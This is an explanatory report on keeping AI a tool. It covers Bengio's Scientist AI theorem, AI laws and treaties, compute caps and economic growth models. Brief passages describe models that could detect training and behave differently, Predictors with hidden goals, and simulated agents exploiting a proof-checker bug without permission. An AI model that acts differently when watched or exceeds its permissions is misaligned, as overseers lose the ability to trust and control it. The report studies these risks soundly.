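If all possible Predictors are sorted into groups by their error on the training objective, *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training starts. *C* is the most that training can multiply that share within a group. If no group starts with more than one dangerous Predictor in a billion, and training multiplies the share by at most a thousand, the chance of ending up with a dangerous one is at most one in a million. This is because the bound holds within every group, so it also holds for the average across groups.

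Nearly all the difficulty is in showing that *C* and *R* are small. Bengio's team argues that *R* is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In one example, a guard for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical messages for each of 100 users to cause such harm. If 1 per cent of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 1 in 10^20,000.

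But errors in neural networks are often related. A Predictor that underrates one kind of emotional pressure might make the same mistake in all 10,000 cases. The theorem does not assume independence, and the team acknowledges that its argument for rarity could fail if dangerous errors lie along the directions in which Predictors with similar scores most often differ. The extremely small number therefore illustrates the argument but is not an estimate of the real risk.

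The argument for a small *C* is that training gets no direct signal about which Predictors are dangerous, so it could favour them only by accident. That seems plausible, but it leaves open how strongly training might favour them by accident. The team suggests training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar errors. The search could refute a claim that dangerous Predictors are rare, if it found many, but it could not prove the claim.

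| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The ideal posterior treats equally likely futures alike | Proved |
| The chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most *C* × *R* | Proved, given a limit on *C* |
| Dangerous Predictors are rare at every level of error | Argued |
| Training does not make them much more common | Argued |
| Factual statements keep their intended meaning | Argued, with tests proposed |
| Enough computing brings the Predictor close to the posterior | Assumed |
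| Nobody has rigged the data or starting assumptions | Assumed |
| Answers that pass the guard one by one stay within the total limit | Assumed for the ideal posterior |

LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI, describes the result as a formal case and not an absolute guarantee in its statement *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The result covers hidden goals that arise in the Predictor, but not isolated errors with other causes. The theorem measures harm by the posterior's probabilities, so it also does not help with a hazard that the data give no reason to expect. The network might also contain knowledge that never appears in its stated explanations. Making those explanations contribute to the prediction reduces this problem, but LawZero does not claim to have solved it.

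### Turning the Predictor into an agent

The proof does not rule out someone building the Predictor into an agent, as Bengio's team acknowledges in the abstract. Bengio and colleagues had already noted in 2025 that a user could do this with the kind of loop the wrapper argument describes. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon may be able to get them from the Predictor without the loop.

The proposed defence is a second copy of Scientist AI that checks questions and answers for danger. But anyone who controls the software can leave the check out, so Bengio and colleagues also call for laws and treaties. A developer could also lose the guarantee by accident, because training the Predictor further on whether its advice succeeds would restore the feedback that the design removes.

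LawZero itself plans to use the Predictor with agents. In Lu and Bengio's account, a scaffold receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes actions, while the Predictor evaluates them. The Predictor is then Tool AI inside a system that may well be an AI agent. The theorem covers only a single Predictor, not the rest of the system. Whether several Predictors would be safe together is an open question.

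### What LawZero has built

In July 2026 LawZero had about 40 staff and had not decided on a final product, according to Patriquin's (2026) *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. LawZero's immediate aim was to build a guard that other companies could attach to their models. Later that month LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI at scale.

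LawZero's *Research* page listed three papers in late November 2026, and none of them reported results from a trained Scientist AI. Two describe the design, and the third reports an experiment on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The researchers disturbed a model's internal signals at one sentence and then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models identified the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes use one of these disturbances, called dropout, during training, so a model might be able to detect that it is being trained and behave differently. This is a reason to worry about current models, but it doesn't show that Scientist AI would work.

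Earlier work provides some evidence for parts of the design. Researchers have trained neural networks to generate causal theories roughly in proportion to how well the evidence supports them. As of 2025, however, they had done this only for specialised theories short enough for networks much smaller than the leading models. Bengio and colleagues said that researchers had yet to show how the methods would scale.

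### Cost and capability

The full design would be expensive because Bengio's team at LawZero would have to label a vast amount of text and train a new model from scratch. The team does not want to start from an existing language model because the resulting system would also imitate people. In the short term, LawZero plans to adapt existing models into guards, which is much cheaper, but the 2026 theorem does not cover this approach.

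Running a guard also costs money. Bengio and colleagues want the guard to be at least as capable as the AI it checks. The guard needs two forecasts for every proposed action, and each forecast may involve averaging over several sets of possible explanations. A bank might pay for this before a large transfer but not before every database search.

It is also unclear how capable the Predictor would be. Bengio's team argues that it could do everything language models can, because one could in principle recover next-word predictions from its answers, but the team has not tested this. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that systems which learn an explicit model of the world had generally been less successful outside games and simulations, where the rules are already known. Scientist AI also would not learn from real-world success, which could be a serious handicap on tasks that take practice.

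This design might need less real data, since its world model can generate practice examples. Bengio and colleagues also expect more computing power to make it safer, because training moves it toward a single correct answer. By contrast, an agent with a badly chosen reward can get worse with more computing power, because it finds better ways to exploit the mistake.

### Whether prediction is enough for research

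Bengio and colleagues argue that a system can design good experiments without being an agent. In the drug trial, retesting the three patients with the old kits would teach the doctors little, because both theories predict more abnormal readings. Retesting them with new kits would help show which theory is right. Scientist AI could simulate the results of each experiment under each theory and favour the experiments likely to reduce uncertainty most. People would then carry out an experiment and add the results to the data.

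Predictive AI has already helped scientists a great deal, most famously by predicting the shapes of proteins. Having AI design experiments is riskier than having it answer fixed questions, because a system that chooses experiments to reduce uncertainty could do so by tampering with the source of its data. Bengio and colleagues propose excluding such plans from the system's options and having a guard check the rest. People would still have to choose the questions, because an experiment can reduce uncertainty without revealing anything useful.

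Gwern's argument about delay is harder to answer. A laboratory whose experiments take weeks loses little by having a person approve each one, but in software research an experiment may take seconds. Bengio's team would let the scaffold run searches, simulations and code by itself and return the results to the Predictor as information. This would remove the delay, but the scaffold would then be an AI agent, and the safety of the system would depend on code that the theorem does not cover.

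## Laws, treaties and past restraint

Because developers can leave out safeguards like Scientist AI's guard, keeping powerful AI a tool would require rules as well as engineering. Rules can limit how much AI does on its own, how capable it becomes, or how fast developers improve it. Only limits on autonomy separate tools from agents, and by December 2026 few laws or proposals contained them. Limits on capability and the pace of development might still stop or delay the most dangerous agents.

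### Aguirre's four measures

Aguirre's plan starts with hardware because chips are much harder to copy than software. Training a leading model takes an enormous number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications, and only a few companies can supply chips that are fast enough. One firm, ASML, builds the machines that etch the chips, and another, TSMC, makes most of the chips. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* compares this computing power to enriched uranium, which is also scarce, expensive and hard to produce.

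The first measure is compute oversight. Companies would count the operations they use and report any model that takes more than 10^25 FLOP to train or runs at more than 10^18 FLOP per second. Very roughly, 1,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips work at that speed, and they would need about four months to perform 10^25 operations. If a large model helps to train a small one, the large model's total counts toward the small one's, so a firm couldn't get under the threshold by training a small model on a large one's output. But discarded versions don't count, so a company could train many and keep the best.

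Second, governments would cap computation. Aguirre proposes a limit of 10^27 FLOP on the total computation used to produce a model's output, including its training, and a speed limit of 10^20 FLOP per second. When he wrote in March 2025, nobody had trained a model with that much computation.

The chips could help enforce the cap. Each would hold a secret key for signing messages. A regulator could license a chip to do a fixed amount of work, after which it would stop until the regulator renewed the licence. The regulator could also check where a chip is, because no signal travels faster than light. If a chip returns a signed message within two milliseconds, it can't be more than 300 kilometres away.

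The United States would first ask companies to stop any training run above the cap and warn other countries that it might lift this pause if they did not do the same. Within about a year, it would require companies to register large training runs and chip makers to add the controls. It would then negotiate a treaty with China and others, and a new agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would oversee it. The agency could lower the cap if better methods made the permitted amount of computing more dangerous.

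The third measure is strict liability for systems that are at once highly autonomous, general and capable. If such a system emptied a hospital's bank account, the hospital could recover its whole loss from either the developer or the company hosting the model, without proving that anyone had been careless. The developer and the host would then have to divide the bill between them. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence and, in the worst cases, go to prison. American law already applies strict liability to people who transport explosives and, as Keep the Future Human notes, to the owners of wild animals.

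A developer could return to ordinary liability, which depends on fault, by showing that its system is weak, narrow, "passive", or safe and controllable. A system would also qualify if its computing use fell below a threshold, set at no more than a tenth of the caps.

Regulators would sort AI systems into tiers. Many of the requirements involve a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe.

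| Tier | Type of system | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on the use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety plan | A guaranteed limit on the risk of major harm, and a kill switch that nobody can remove |
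| RT-4 | Above either compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The cap applies regardless of how autonomous a system is. A Scientist AI trained with 2 × 10^27 FLOP would be illegal, while an agent trained with a tenth as much could be sold if its developer satisfied the regulator. The liability rules and the tiers favour tools, but perhaps less than Aguirre intends. His "passive" systems must be very limited in their ability to act "even under modest modification". The wrapper argument implies that a general model anyone can download would probably fail this test, even if nobody had yet made it act. A company that keeps its model on its own servers and controls what people connect to it would have a better case that the model passes.

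### Binding law in late 2026

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, comes closest to a binding limit on autonomy. It covers "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants and deciding who gets a loan. Developers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, disregard their output and stop them, and organisations that use them must assign someone competent to oversee them. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's July 2026 report on the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

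Even when these duties apply, they will not generally require a person to approve each action. Someone who watches a system and can stop it is an "observer", the level on Safin and Balta's scale that gives the system the most autonomy. The duties also depend on the use. An agent that rejects job applicants needs an overseer, but one that orders office furniture probably doesn't. Keep the Future Human adds that the Act exempts military AI, is hard to enforce against American firms, and restricts the use of dangerous systems in Europe without preventing anyone from developing them.

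In the United States, the binding rules for the most powerful models come from state laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A developer can comply with such rules and still sell a fully autonomous agent.

### Guidance and pledges

Singapore released a framework for AI agents at Davos on 22 January 2026. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, found no other formal framework devoted to agentic AI. Singapore's framework defines agentic AI as systems that plan across several steps to reach specified objectives, though it notes that there is no agreed definition of an agent. It advises companies to limit an agent's autonomy and access to data, and to choose points at which a person must approve the next step. This is close to keeping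 AI a tool, at least for the most consequential steps, but the framework is advisory and carries no penalties of its own.

The White House accord of September 2026 is a voluntary agreement between President Trump and six AI companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its subjects as internal controls, audits and company board oversight. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That seems a fair description of what the accord restricts. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own controls, but the company can still give its models as much autonomy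 as it likes.

In a statement on 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to pursue a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial uses. The compact would limit AI autonomy if governments required humans to approve certain AI actions, but if it left "control" vague, governments could comply by requiring only a stop button.

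Britain has no comparable law. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes the country's long preference for having existing regulators govern how people use AI. The government elected in 2024 promised to regulate the development of the most advanced systems as well, but had not done so when the paper was written.

### Bills and plans to slow down

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written rules for it. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that no one could then deploy an advanced system without federal approval. A person who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could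 face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty".

The bill's reach depends on its definition of superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This is a much lower bar than most people would expect from the word, and it might cover models already on sale. The summary separately includes systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Neither criterion depends on whether a person approves what the system does, so the bill could ban a highly capable Scientist AI but allow a mediocre agent that runs unattended.

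Senate negotiators have also drafted a narrower bill. It would override state AI laws, give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects President Trump to veto any regulation they pass.

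Several proposals would slow AI development without stopping it. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In a debate collected in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the AI safety researcher Daniel Eth compared a pause to braking a car. Pacing, as Eth understood it, was like not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles per hour, at least until someone could turn the engine off. Another participant liked the idea but did not know how to measure the speed limit.

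Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made a more detailed proposal. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued in September that developers must slow their progress so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, followed in November with five principles for legislation:

- companies assess the risks whenever they start training a leading model or using it internally;
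- government agencies or licensed outsiders test these models, and the government can block training or release;
- outside evaluators work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee;
- a speed limit prevents AI from fully taking over the work of improving AI;
- the law moderates how fast the whole industry advances.

The speed limit could be a waiting period before a much stronger model may help develop its successors. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) gives the proposed wait as 60 to 90 days. If a company produces such a model once a year, a 90-day wait lengthens the cycle by at most a quarter. If AI had cut the cycle to a month, the same wait could make it four times as long. The rule would therefore delay development only slightly while progress was slow, but substantially if AI began improving itself quickly.

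Anthropic waits 14 days before letting a new model do research on its successors, and it delayed training its next model from November to January, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Such a waiting period limits autonomy only in AI research. During it, the company could still sell the model as an agent that runs a customer's accounts department. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

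| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it mainly limits |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law, with the high-risk duties postponed | Autonomy, in certain uses |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Law | None of the three; they require disclosure |
| Singapore's framework | Guidance | Autonomy |
| White House accord | Voluntary pledge | None of the three; it covers controls and audits |
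| Manchester Compact | Proposed international agreement | Possibly autonomy |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill | Capability, and speed during the pause |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Draft bill | Capability, by blocking unsafe models |
| Amodei's plan | Proposal for legislation | Speed, and dangerous capabilities |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Open letter | Speed |

### What a law would have to call an agent

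No major treaty or statute contains a widely adopted definition of agentic AI. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) compares eleven legal and policy frameworks and concludes that most of them focus on the wrong features of AI systems. For example, the G7 countries concentrate on "the most advanced" models, although an older, smaller model can also be an agent if someone runs it in a loop and lets it change a database. The paper recommends that regulators focus on the loop, the permissions and the code around the model.

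They also reject the usual legal phrase "varying levels of autonomy", arguing that a system either runs in a loop or doesn't. This argument is less convincing, because a loop that stops for approval after every step is very different from one that stops after a thousand, and a £50 spending limit is different from a £50,000 one. Laws could regulate those quantities directly. A rule that a named person must approve any payment above £10,000 needs no definition of an agent, and an inspector could check compliance against bank records. Many organisations similarly require two signatures on a large cheque.

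Such a rule would still have to specify who is responsible when approval becomes rubber-stamping. Reed and colleagues point out that regulation normally assumes the responsible person understands the risks and can control them. With AI, the developer may know a model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, while the customer knows the use but not the weaknesses. A firm that adapts the model for a particular industry may understand neither fully. Reed and colleagues would keep the user primarily responsible and give the others a share based on what they knew and could have prevented.

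Osmond and Jego are stricter with developers. If an agent reads private data it did not need, they blame whoever gave it access. That is a sensible starting point for a court, but it assumes people know what they have made possible. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated conference in which the agents exploited a bug in the proof checker without permission.

Governments have found it easier to regulate autonomous machines that do one job. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 sets up schemes for certifying self-driving vehicles and their operators, including what amounts to a driving test. Examiners can write that test because they know what a car is supposed to do. It is much harder to write one for an agent that may do tasks as different as booking flights and editing software.

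### How a compute cap wears out

A compute cap avoids having to define an agent, but developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. The table below assumes that the computing needed for a given capability halves every year. The first column of figures shows how much computing today's methods would need to match what a cap fixed at 10^27 FLOP would allow. The second shows how low the cap would have to go to keep permitted capability where it is now.

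| Years from now | A fixed cap is equivalent to | Cap needed to keep capability constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^27 | 1 × 10^27 |
| 1 | 2 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 8 × 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| 5 | 3.2 × 10^28 | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| 7 | 1.3 × 10^29 | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10^30 | 9.8 × 10^23 |

The fixed cap keeps a dangerous system illegal for only about three years and four months if the system would take ten times the permitted computing today, and for about six years and eight months if it would take a hundred times the permitted amount.

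Lowering the cap each year solves that problem, but regulators who began by supervising a handful of giant companies would end up supervising universities and fairly ordinary businesses. After seven years, the cap would be below 10^25 FLOP, the level at which companies must start reporting under Aguirre's proposal. After ten years, 1,000 H100 chips could reach the cap in 11 days, whereas they would need more than 30 years to reach the original one.

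Keep the Future Human cites a study in which the chips needed for a given level of computing performance got about 30 per cent cheaper each year. If that continued and the computing needed for a training run also halved each year, a run that costs $100 million today would cost about $4 million in three years and $500,000 in five.

The computing a system needs may fall by more than half each year. The same study found that the computing needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a system needing ten times the cap would become legal after two and a half years. AI may also speed up the search for better methods. The economics blog Noahpinion reports that in a project on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 per cent and two human researchers improved it by 23 per cent. Each group had five to seven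 days.

Aguirre acknowledges that caps will get harder to maintain and may become irrelevant. He values them mainly for the delay they would provide. On these figures, the delay might be a few years, which is useful only if governments use it to build something that lasts longer.

### Computing spent while a model runs

Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it work longer on each problem or by running many copies together. A law that counted only the computing used in training would not cover these methods. Aguirre's proposal would cover them because his 10^27 limit includes the computing used to produce an answer, and his second limit applies to speed.

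Still, the speed limit is high enough for many AI agents to run at once. A model that uses a trillion parameters at a time needs about two trillion operations to produce one token, which is a word or part of one. At 10^20 operations per second, a system could produce 50 million tokens a second, enough for a million agents writing 50 tokens per second each. Even at a hundredth of the limit, it could run 10,000 of them. The limit might prevent a runaway superintelligence, as Aguirre intended, but it would not make an accounts department's software wait for a person. He relies on his liability rules and tiers for that.

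### Copied models and rival states

Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run the models. Aguirre would not exempt these models. A developer that faced strict liability for every copy might well stop publishing its strongest models. That would make the rules easier to enforce, but fewer people would control the technology. Ending publication would not affect the copies people already have, or a developer in a country that ignores the rules.

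The same difficulty applies to whole countries, because a company can move to avoid a local ban. Aguirre thinks the United States and China would each have to decide independently not to build superintelligence, and only then agree on how to check on each other. He also endorses a more centralised plan called "A Narrow Path", in which a single international body would run all development of the most advanced AI, but he expects it to need even more political will.

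According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic said in June 2026 that it would support a pause if several well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped under the same conditions. Any such agreement would need a credible way to show that laboratories had slowed down, according to Scientific American. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations praised the company for raising the alarm but argued that it had understated the "extraordinary barriers" to controlling the technology.

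Amodei would answer the worry about China by slowing AI in democracies while denying China advanced chips and remote access to data centres, and preventing it from stealing models. This may preserve a lead that democracies could use to work on safety. But it also gives China a strong reason to make its own chips, which would lack the controls that Aguirre wants American suppliers to install. That would weaken a treaty based on hardware, which works best while everyone depends on the same few manufacturers.

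### The critics' case

David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself. Large AI companies can afford auditors, safety cases and embedded evaluators more easily than a new competitor can. A rule that froze AI near its present level would also protect whoever is ahead. The companies' enthusiasm makes this suspicion more plausible. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day.

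Others doubt that the companies mean it. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. Keep the Future Human argues that AI companies say they favour reasonable regulation but nearly always oppose specific laws. Most opposed SB 1047, a fairly mild California bill, publicly or in private.

These objections apply to some measures more than others. Licences and audits can favour large firms, especially if those firms help write the standards. A compute cap of 10^27 FLOP would bind the richest developers first and not affect a start-up training a small model. Amodei wants a law because, he argues, voluntary safety fails if even one company defects. That argument doesn't depend on his motives, but regulators would be wise to get the details of the law from someone else.

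Restrictions also delay benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a broad pause might lead to many avoidable deaths, and how much added safety would justify them is partly an economic question. Requiring a person to approve payments or medical orders would delay these benefits much less, because researchers could still use the most capable models to look for drugs. Aguirre argues that good regulation changes the direction of innovation and not the amount, but this is too optimistic about his own cap, which would prohibit large tools as well as large agents.

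Compute oversight would also give governments considerable power, because a regulator that can switch off chips by withholding a licence could do so to a political opponent as well as a reckless company. Aguirre concedes that his scheme looks a lot like nationalising computation, and he expects objections about privacy. He would let inspectors measure only how much computing takes place, without access to the data or the models, and he considers this safer than letting a government merge with the companies that own the most powerful AI.

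### Technologies that people have held back

Restraint has worked before, though usually under easier conditions than AI presents. Cloning a human is probably possible, since scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and a Chinese team announced cloned monkeys in 2018, but nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned baby. Dozens of countries ban the practice, most scientists find it repugnant, and hardly anyone stands to make money from it. Restraint on editing the genes of embryos also held after He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018. Other scientists condemned him, a Chinese court sent him to prison, and the practice did not spread.

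Restraint on supersonic flight lasted half a century even though the technology had commercial backers. In 1973 the United States banned civilian aircraft from breaking the sound barrier over land because of the noise. Airlines had little reason to fight the ban, since supersonic aircraft used so much fuel that few passengers could afford to fly on them. Violations would also have been easy to detect, because people on the ground would have heard them. But a later government can reverse such a ban, and in June 2025 President Trump ordered the aviation regulator to repeal this one.

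Governments have limited the spread of nuclear weapons without preventing it. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, yet only nine have them now. Inspectors can track enriched uranium, and many countries that could have built a bomb relied on an ally's instead. The great powers showed much less restraint and built tens of thousands of warheads. Aguirre writes that armies have chosen not to breed genetically engineered soldiers, but that there are few cases of anyone preventing a major power from developing military technology it badly wanted.

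Scientific American reports that Anthropic's loose model for a pause is arms control for intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. The treaty worked for a long time between bitter rivals, but it ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile.

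The ban on biological weapons failed badly in its early years. The Soviet Union signed the convention against them in 1972, then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people. The convention had no inspection system, and a laboratory that makes weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines. Some Soviet leaders also suspected the Americans were cheating, although the United States had given up its own offensive programme in 1969.

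AI is harder to restrain than most of these technologies because so many people profit from it. Countries lost almost nothing by giving up cloning, but if a firm gives up AI agents, its staff must spend time every day on work the agents could do. Only nuclear weapons offered governments a comparable strategic reward, and the most powerful governments built them.

Inspectors could find a large training run from its site's electricity supply or purchases. Reaching 10^27 FLOP in four months takes about 100,000 H100 chips, which draw about 70 megawatts, excluding cooling. But if the computing needed halves every year, after seven years about 800 chips could produce an equally capable model, and those would fit in an ordinary office building. An agent in use is even harder to detect, because from outside a company it looks like any other software.

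AI models are much easier to copy than missiles. Inspectors could count missiles and watch a crew cut them up, and a country that wanted more had to build them. Someone who steals or downloads a model can make a thousand copies within hours. A treaty on training therefore has to work before a dangerous model exists. Rules about particular actions can start later and tolerate some cheating, because a bank can refuse a payment that no person has approved, however many copies of the model request it.

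## Models of growth with tools and with agents

How much an economy would lose by keeping AI a tool depends on how much AI could add to growth, which economists disagree about. Forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade run from 0.1 to 30 per cent, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Most forecasters treat AI as a single technology and don't consider whether a person stays in charge of it.

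*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2025), models two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI helps people but can never replace them. In Agent World, AI can do any job at least as well as an average person, and firms can create more AI workers by buying more computing hardware. Both economies start with the same population, capital and technology. Sytsma intends them as extremes, and Agent World assumes that somebody has already made the agents safe.

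### Two production functions

A production function is a formula for how much an economy makes from its inputs. Tool World has a standard one:

*Y* = *K*^α × (*A* × *H*)^(1 − α)

*Y* is output (GDP), *K* is physical capital such as machines and buildings, *H* is the number of human workers, and *A* is technology, the stock of useful knowledge that makes each worker more productive. Sytsma sets α at 0.35, so 1 per cent more capital raises output by about 0.35 per cent, and 1 per cent more workers or 1 per cent more knowledge raises it by about 0.65 per cent.

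Agent World adds one term:

*Y* = *K*^α × (*A* × (*H* + ω*N*))^(1 − α)

*N* is the number of AI workers, and ω (omega) is the number of people each of them can replace. If there is one AI worker for every human and ω is 1, the effective workforce doubles. Output rises by 57 per cent at once (2^0.65 ≈ 1.57) and eventually doubles as firms build more capital.

The plus sign in that formula means that AI workers are perfect substitutes for people. This is a strong assumption, because it implies that a shortage of plumbers can never hold the economy back as long as there is enough AI.

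### From chips to workers

Agent World spends between 0.3 and 10 per cent of its output on computing hardware each year. The price of hardware falls by 15 per cent a year, and 15 per cent of the existing stock wears out or becomes obsolete. The number of AI workers depends on the stock of hardware, *Q*:

*N* = χ × *Q*

Here χ (chi) is the number of full-time AI workers that one unit of hardware can support. The unit is a petaFLOP-day, the work a computer does in a day at 10^15 operations per second. Sytsma lets χ range from 0.00001 to 0.01. At the top of the range, a worker needs 100 petaFLOP-days, which is close to what it would take to imitate a human brain for a working year if a brain does about 10^15 operations per second. If 100 petaFLOP-days is the amount needed per year, one H100 chip could run three or four AI workers in this most optimistic case. In the most pessimistic case, one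 worker would need about 270 chips.

From a date between 2026 and 2030, χ also rises as hardware gets cheaper:

χ = χ₀ × (*P*₀ / *P*)^η

χ₀ is the starting value, *P*₀ is the price of hardware in 2025, *P* is its current price, and η (eta) controls how strongly χ responds. By 2045 hardware costs about a twenty-sixth of what it did in 2025. If η is 1, each unit then supports 26 times as many workers as at the start, but if η is 0.1, it supports only 1.4 times as many. Sytsma calls this self-replication, because capable agents might help to build or improve more agents.

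Sytsma is frank about how little evidence there is for these numbers:

| Quantity | Range | Sytsma's description |
|---|---|---|
| Boost that a tool gives a researcher | 10% to 90% | Weakly grounded |
| Share of output spent on computing hardware | 0.3% to 10% | Weakly grounded |
| Human workers replaced by one AI worker (ω) | 1 to 10 | Highly speculative |
| Human researchers replaced by one AI researcher | 1 to 20 | Highly speculative |
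| AI workers per unit of hardware (χ) | 0.00001 to 0.01 | Highly speculative |
| Response of χ to cheaper hardware (η) | 0.1 to 1 | Pure speculation |

Some assumptions favour Agent World. For example, ω never falls below 1, so no AI worker in the model is worse than a person. But the assumptions about cost look cautious. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold each year, because both chips and software improve. In RAND's model, the cost of an AI worker falls only about 1.4-fold each year, even with η at 1. The true decline could be less than fourfold for the jobs that matter here, since more advanced AI may need much more computing.

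### How research differs

AI also affects growth through research. Sytsma's research equation is easiest to follow as a growth rate:

growth rate of *A* = λ × *R* × *A*^(−φ)

*R* is research effort, measured in human researchers. Sytsma sets the constant λ (lambda) so that technology initially grows by 0.9 per cent a year. φ (phi) controls how much harder new ideas become to find as knowledge accumulates. If φ is zero, a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at the same rate for ever. At Sytsma's starting value of 0.45, doubling *A* while *R* stays the same cuts the growth rate by about 27 per cent.

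The equation printed in the report gives the yearly increase in *A*, not its growth rate, as λ × *R* × *A*^φ. (It also puts an exponent on *R*, which Sytsma sets to 1.) The printed form doesn't fit his explanation that a higher φ slows progress, so he probably meant the growth-rate form. The difference matters little at φ = 0.45, because growth falls with *A*^0.55 in the printed form and *A*^0.45 in the other.

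The two worlds differ in what counts towards *R*:

- Tool World: *R* = (1 + ψ) × human researchers
- Agent World: *R* = human researchers + ψ′ × AI researchers

ψ (psi) is the boost from a tool, so a tool can almost double a researcher's output but produces nothing without one. ψ′ is the number of human researchers that an AI researcher is worth. Only about 0.5 per cent of people work in research at the start. That share grows by 1.8 per cent a year, which would take almost 40 years to double it, while Agent World can add researchers as fast as it can add hardware.

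### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times, drawing a different combination of values from the ranges each time.

| Economy | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth | Mean output in 2045, relative to Tool World |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0.97 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.55 |

Tool World grew faster in about 2 per cent of runs, by an average of only 0.1 percentage points a year. This happened when AI workers were inefficient and hardware was scarce. The size of the gap between the worlds depended most on χ, but also heavily on the share of output spent on hardware and the productivity of AI researchers.

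Sytsma also found an apparent threshold. Agents added little to growth when they made up less than a quarter of the research workforce. When they made up at least 90 per cent, Agent World had a large lead in annual growth by 2045, which the report gives variously as more than 15, 25 or more, and more than 30 percentage points. Sytsma infers that an economy that only partly adopts agents may get just a fraction of the benefit.

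That threshold arises partly from the arithmetic of shares. When AIs make up 10 per cent of researchers, there is one AI researcher for every nine human ones. At 50 per cent there is one for each human researcher, at 90 per cent there are nine, and at 99 per cent there are 99. The top group therefore includes economies with far more researchers than the group below. In those economies, hardware also supports more AI workers of every kind, so comparing the groups can't isolate what research contributes.

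### Why the average misleads

Agent World's average lead of 3.55 times is much larger than its typical lead. An economy growing at the median rate of 4.6 per cent for 20 years ends up about 1.65 times as large as one growing at 2 per cent:

(1.046 / 1.02)^20 ≈ 1.65

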